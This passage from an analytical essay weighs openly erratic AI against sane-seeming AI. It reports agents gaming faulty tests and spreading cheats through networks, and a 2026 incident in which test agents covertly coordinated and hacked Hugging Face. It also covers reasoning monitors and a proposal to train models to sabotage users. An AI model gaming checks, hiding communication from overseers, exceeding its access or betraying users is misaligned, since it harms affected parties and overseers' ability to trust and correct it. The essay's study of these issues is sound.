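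Some of the cheating came from apparent permission. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after being told that code would be accepted if it passed the tests. Agents also found a working method in the file, and most copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. The table gives the share of agents that cheated in a later experiment with three models, all of which were told that passing the tests meant acceptance.

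| Model | No accepted cheat in the file | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. Other Claude models may not behave this way, since Vaid cites another team that found Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

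Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. After one round 11% of the agents were cheating, and after three more rounds 30% were. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced the 30% figure to 12%. Cheating did not carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. It carried over more within a single conversation, where 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those who had not.

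In these experiments, a cheat in plain view showed the other agents how to do it, so visibility alone did no good. But a developer who tested these agents one at a time would have found them mostly honest, and would have put a sane-seeming model into a team where nearly all of its copies might cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a faulty test, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work.

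Erratic behaviour can also reach later models through their training text. Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that, because of the articles, posts and screenshots about Sydney, any model trained on internet text will learn the character, much as it learns about the Easter Bunny. In 2024 he found the most striking examples in the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had no later training to cover the character up. He expected commercial models to contain it too, but thought it would be hard to bring out in normal use.

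His examples are samples that people noticed, and he gives no measured rate. The mechanism is still plausible. Kutasov and colleagues found that stories about AIs behaving well improved Claude's behaviour, so stories about AIs behaving badly could worsen it. If so, an openly erratic system can cause a hidden fault in a successor that seems sane.

### Whether the harm stays contained

Defenders of the argument can reply that these harms affect few people at a time and can be put right, whereas a trusted system that fails unnoticed inside a bank, a hospital or an AI company might do greater and irreversible harm to many people at once.

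This is convincing about the worst outcomes. No openly erratic system has caused anything close to the loss of control in Bostrom's story, and people who see an agent misbehave can take away its permissions. Some episodes ended quickly. xAI switched off Grok's replies after 16 hours, and Lemkin got his database back.

The argument is much less convincing about the people whom chatbots have hurt, because no later update can undo a death. Hundreds of millions of people use the same model, so one fault can harm many of them separately without any single incident looking like a disaster. Switching off a product also does not remove what other systems have already learned from it, although developers can filter their training text.

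The two sides are also weighing different kinds of evidence. Suppose erratic chatbots do 1,000 units of harm every year, while a trusted system has a 1% chance each year of a failure that does 50,000. The trusted system's expected harm is 500 units a year, half that of the chatbots. If the chance is 3%, its expected harm is 1,500 units, more than that of the chatbots. Court filings and chat logs can help estimate the harm from erratic chatbots, but nobody has a comparable record for the chance of the large failure. A person who thinks such a failure could be permanent and worldwide will worry about it even if the chance is far below 1%.

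## Whether visible misbehaviour works as a warning

People who prefer open flaws can accept that erratic chatbots hurt people and still argue that a small, visible harm may prevent a much larger one later. They call a visible failure a *warning shot* if people notice it, take it as a sign of a deeper fault and act against the larger danger.

Suppose that 90% of bad failures become known, that people read a third of those as signs of a deeper problem, and that they act on half of that third. Then 15% of failures (0.9 × 1/3 × 0.5) lead to action. A system that misbehaves often would still seem a good source of warnings, because the chance that at least one of ten failures leads to action is about 80%. But that assumes people judge each failure independently, and they may ignore the tenth because nothing came of the first nine.

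### Who sees the failure

Anyone could read what Sydney and MechaHitler wrote. thezvi's *No, Grok, No* quotes Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, who thought it good news that Grok's posts had appeared on a publicly searchable social network. But companies test their newest models in private, and the most serious failure so far began during such testing.

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that the company had found no tampering with its public models. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) explains that they had been trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

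OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the test but had meant to keep them off the internet and away from one another. According to an independent review by METR and Redwood Research, cited in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*, about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of them already had the answer they needed but carried on because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had got it.

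OpenAI's staff had several chances to catch this. In late May an internal team saw one agent using a message board and others reaching the internet, but the people who handled an outage in early July did not hear about it. They treated the outage as a security problem and rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the board, then let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had a new board. An alert on 19 July led staff to the cause, about eight weeks after the first sighting. OpenAI already used software to read its models' written reasoning in much of its training and internal coding work, but not in these tests. It later found that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

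The public learned of all this because a victim spoke up and OpenAI chose to do so too. Booth explains that laws in California and New York require large AI companies to report a safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. An OpenAI employee told him that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. In November 2026 Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that those models had been hard to contain in internal tests. So employees may be seeing many warnings that customers never see.

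A model can also behave much better in the version customers use than in testing. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the surrounding computers during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. A model that behaves erratically in testing may therefore seem sane to everyone else.

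### What people take the failure to mean

Gwern doubts that visible misbehaviour is enough to warn people. He argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw from an event, not something they observe directly. A warning shot by definition stops short of disaster, so anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary can always dismiss it as a minor bug. People who promise to worry about AI once there has been a warning shot are, in effect, promising to believe in the risk after an event that makes them believe in it.

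He also expects early attempts at deception or threats to look incompetent, even endearing. A small child who coldly threatens to kill an adult is funny, he writes, because almost all children grow into decent people. If many didn't, parents would find such stories frightening. Nobody has a comparable reason to expect a threatening model's successors to behave better.

Gwern's main example is Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Microsoft told testers that very long chats "can confuse the underlying chat model" and limited them to five exchanges per session and 50 a day. Gwern says Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, saw Sydney as an easily patched bug, but Gwern thinks the patches fixed nothing fundamental. Meanwhile, people set Sydney's outbursts to music and made memes of them, until nobody could take a new one seriously.

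Microsoft's reading might have been correct, since Sydney may only have been playing a character. If so, treating the fault as shallow was not a mistake. Gwern's complaint is strongest when observers cannot tell how deep a fault goes, and almost no one could in February 2023.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI development with older kinds of engineering. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to a probable cause, a damaged wire near a leaky coolant line, and saw how the pure oxygen in the cabin had made it worse. They changed the design, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI system misbehaves, its makers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare. They can't trace the behaviour to a faulty part, because nobody designed the model's inner workings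 piece by piece.

After the July incident, OpenAI's researchers went back through the training records and found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or the code that marks the answers, had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, as had forbidden communication between agents. Training had rewarded the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to try the same things in the test. This connects the incident to an earlier and more general fault, so people who took it as a sign of a deeper problem were right. But the finding only covers how often the model did certain things, and doesn't identify what in the model produced them.

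Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason to expect people to misread warnings. They argue that a system able to overpower humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any disaster that serves as a warning will come from a weaker system. People can then draw a lesson about weak systems. If a terrorist made a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, AI companies might answer that the danger lay in bad users and that they must hurry to build defences. If the terrorist had first tricked the chatbot into helping, the companies might answer that a smarter one would have seen through the trick. The public in Bostrom's story draws the same inference after the driverless truck crashes.

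People may not realise at first that an AI system caused a disaster. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development imagine a system that runs intensive care machines and kills several thousand patients because it has decided that their deaths would minimise cost and suffering. News would arrive from one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut and another a faulty update, and a bereaved family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. These campaigners think that people will recognise such an event only if somebody has already taught them what it would mean.

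Reactions to the Hugging Face break-in partly support this. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI used its announcement to argue that models with strong hacking skills could help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the breach proved "a point we've long believed", that safety requires openness and broad access to AI. Each company treated the breach as support for its own business. *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which had long warned of uncontrollable AI, treated it as a demonstration of that risk.

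These readings aren't equally good, however. Christiano argues in his Toronto lectures that the incident unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control. This is a strong claim, but it can be checked against the record, and the agents' notes support part of it. Some recognised that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised and went ahead, while others declined to join in. But they all began with the narrow aim of passing a test.

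OpenAI had an obvious motive to call the incident a bug, but called it a "warning shot" for itself and the world. From Gwern's argument, one would have expected a response closer to Microsoft's in 2023.

### Whether anyone acts

Many historical examples support the sceptics. Yudkowsky and Soares describe humanity's response to AI incidents up to August 2025 as a "collective shrug". They point out that governments did not stop the small amount of research that makes viruses more dangerous, even after COVID-19, which some researchers suspect began with a laboratory accident. The attacks of 11 September 2001 did produce a violent response, but much of it was directed at Iraq, which had little to do with them. Some American officials had already wanted to remove Iraq's government, and the attacks gave them an opportunity.

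Gwern adds that near misses can make people bolder. When a fault causes no accident, engineers often conclude that it was harmless, a habit known as *normalisation of deviance*. That is why inquiries into plane crashes and factory explosions find so many earlier incidents that people ignored.

A frightened reaction could also do damage. Some years ago, one pessimist considered an AI disaster at least a tenth as deadly and shocking as the September 2001 attacks, and guessed that such an event in 2023 would have had an 85% chance of changing nothing important, a 12% chance of making matters a lot worse and a 3% chance of making them a lot better. These figures were admittedly rough. Strict rules might bind only the most careful companies, and the disaster might convince governments that AI was powerful enough to be worth racing for. If a warning shot has to be that severe, none had occurred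 by December 2026, because the Hugging Face break-in killed nobody.

Other writers think warnings can work if people prepare for them. Governments seldom regulate a theoretical danger, so a real failure makes regulation much easier to justify, especially if somebody has already drafted the law. These writers also expect more warnings than Bostrom did. Today's models are very good at some things and poor at others, and companies replace them every few months, so a misaligned one might act early and clumsily. Some engineers value accidents mainly as detailed cases to study, as air crash investigators do, however politicians respond.

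Yudkowsky and Soares also want people to prepare, so the two camps disagree less than it seems. They differ on how much a visible failure achieves where nobody has prepared.

Sydney's misbehaviour had very little effect as a warning. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reports a social media backlash against the limit on chats. Microsoft soon raised the limit to six exchanges per session and 60 a day, and promised to bring back longer chats. By 8 March 2023 the limit was ten per session and 120 a day, according to Digital Trends, and Microsoft's explanation was that quality was steadily improving. Bing passed 100 million daily users at about the same time, which Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* credits largely to the chatbot and other AI features.

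Grok's outburst in July 2025 caused xAI some embarrassment. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, resigned the day after the worst posts without giving a reason. By thezvi's count, this was the third and worst episode of its kind, after Grok's fixation on South Africa and an instruction not to criticise particular people. On 14 July, six days after the posts, the US Defense Department's AI office announced contracts worth up to 200 million dollars each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon aims to bolster national security with major investments* (2025) called xAI's inclusion the more surprising. The episode didn't stop the contract, but the award is weak evidence of how officials judged the episode, because they had presumably chosen the four companies well before the posts appeared.

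The July 2026 incident had much larger effects. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who usually advocates faster AI development, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models, moved staff to security and safety, and at the end of August was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. When one of the most serious alerts goes off, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also rewarding models for stopping, or for reporting that a task is broken, when they cannot complete it honestly.

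Anthropic also acted after finding unauthorised access by its own models. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set conditions before going back. It adds that neither company was stopping altogether. In a statement published on 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) notes that senior executives were among those who signed.

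Competition limits how far any company will hold back on its own. AI companies are roughly in a prisoner's dilemma, where two players would both do better if both held back, but each gains by racing ahead whatever the other does. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lose customers to a more capable rival. Some of the employees who signed the statement wanted governments involved because a company that slows down loses out unless its rivals slow down too.

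Members of Congress moved quickly at first. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the break-in. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*, the bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so, with fines of up to 20 million dollars a day for refusing. Work on a bill this detailed almost certainly began before the announcement, so it looks like the preparation that the optimists recommend.

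In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI developers were "gambling with our lives". Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune then began work on a safety bill. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites people close to the negotiations who said that his resignation was the main motive. If they are right, his resignation and warning did more to produce the bill than seven weeks of news about rogue agents. But the two effects can't be cleanly separated, because the break-in had given people a reason to listen to him.

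Public concern led to calls for action over the rest of that month, but these met resistance. Senators of both parties sent OpenAI separate questions about the breach, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026). On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and Altman and Elon Musk expressed support. On 14 September President Trump called the fears a "hoax" and argued that the government already had enough authority and that restrictions could help China. The next day ten House members from both parties urged the chamber's leaders to pass legislation in response to "these warning shots". Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill. The House then left a day early for a recess that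 would last through the midterm elections, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

Several companies later signed an agreement with Trump to regulate themselves. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) reports that at the end of November Amodei was still calling for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents". He called the delay very substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

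If we take him at his word, the delay shows that a company can slow down without a new failure prompting it, which weakens the case that visible flaws are needed. But the delay came four months after the break-in and three months after Anthropic's earlier pause, and Amodei had been campaigning for a slowdown since September. The summer's incidents may well have made the delay easier to justify to staff and shareholders, even if none of them caused it.

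Across these episodes, the strength of the response depended far more on how capable the system was than on how strange it sounded. Sydney threatened people and Grok praised Hitler, yet both companies were expanding their products within weeks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face wrote nothing abusive, but they were competent and attacked a real company, and their maker admitted that it had taken days to notice. This weakens the hope that erratic chatbots will keep the public alert, because the failure that moved people came from a very capable system, while the harm was still small. BetaKit quotes Christiano describing this and similar events as "very small-scale harms", which he fears might become irreversible with more powerful systems.

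### Making models unreliable on purpose

If natural failures are poor or late warnings, developers could supply artificial ones. Some people who worry about sane-seeming systems have asked what would happen if companies trained models to betray or sabotage their users occasionally, but often enough that most people experienced it. Users would then think hard before giving a model power they couldn't check. They might still let it write software, because tests and colleagues can catch bad code, but they would hesitate to let it run a company, because nobody can easily tell a malicious business decision from a poor one.

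Supporters offer two analogies. Netflix has a program called Chaos Monkey that randomly shuts down parts of its own service, so engineers have to build the service to survive such failures. The Dutch traffic engineer Hans Monderman removed signs, signals and kerbs from streets so that drivers, cyclists and pedestrians had to share the space. Accidents fell at a busy junction in the town of Drachten because people who were unsure of the rules slowed down and looked at one another.

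The Chaos Monkey analogy is limited because Netflix's engineers know that it is running, and it damages only a service that they can restart. Someone whose assistant has deliberately given bad medical advice has neither protection. The Drachten analogy is limited too, because a driver there can see the cyclist he is about to hit, but a client reading a contract summary can't see the clause that it leaves out. Caution helps most where a closer look would reveal the danger, so the traffic result applies best to tasks that are easy to check, which are also the tasks where sane-seeming systems worry people least.

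In the earlier example, an unchecked system fails on 1% of tasks, and each failure costs everyone together 1,000, of which the user bears 100. The total loss is 10 per task. Suppose the developer adds deliberate failures on another 4% of tasks, and users respond by checking everything, which costs 1 per task and catches 90% of failures. The uncaught genuine failures now cost 1 per task, the uncaught deliberate ones 4, and checking 1. The total loss falls from 10 to 6 per task, so deliberate failures could work as a warning in principle.

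But the user, who bears only a tenth of the damage, sees her loss per task rise from 1.0 to 1.5, which gives her good reason to switch to a competitor whose model doesn't misbehave. The benefit also disappears if checks are poor. If users caught only 9% of failures, as Huang and colleagues inferred for their clinician, the total loss would rise from 10 to about 46. Supporters of the idea concede the problem of competition and expect that no company would do this, partly for legal reasons. They present it as a way of thinking about how pleasant systems affect people's caution, and don't claim it would make the systems themselves safer.

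Training a model to betray its users in small ways may also lead it to betray them in larger ones, since training GPT-4o on a small amount of insecure code made it hostile in general. Accounts of the betrayals would end up on the internet and in the training text of later models, as Sydney's outbursts did. Real sabotage would also become harder to find, because a developer who saw a model spoil somebody's work would have to work out whether it was doing what it had been trained to do or something worse.

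Most of these objections apply much less to the planted errors that Yin and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues suggest than to training the model to misbehave, as long as separate software inserts the errors and removes any that the checker misses before they do harm. In the example, harmless errors that kept users checking would reduce the total loss to 2 per task, compared with 6 for deliberate betrayal. The user would still lose slightly more than if she never checked, 1.1 against 1.0, so her employer or a regulator would have to give her an incentive to check.
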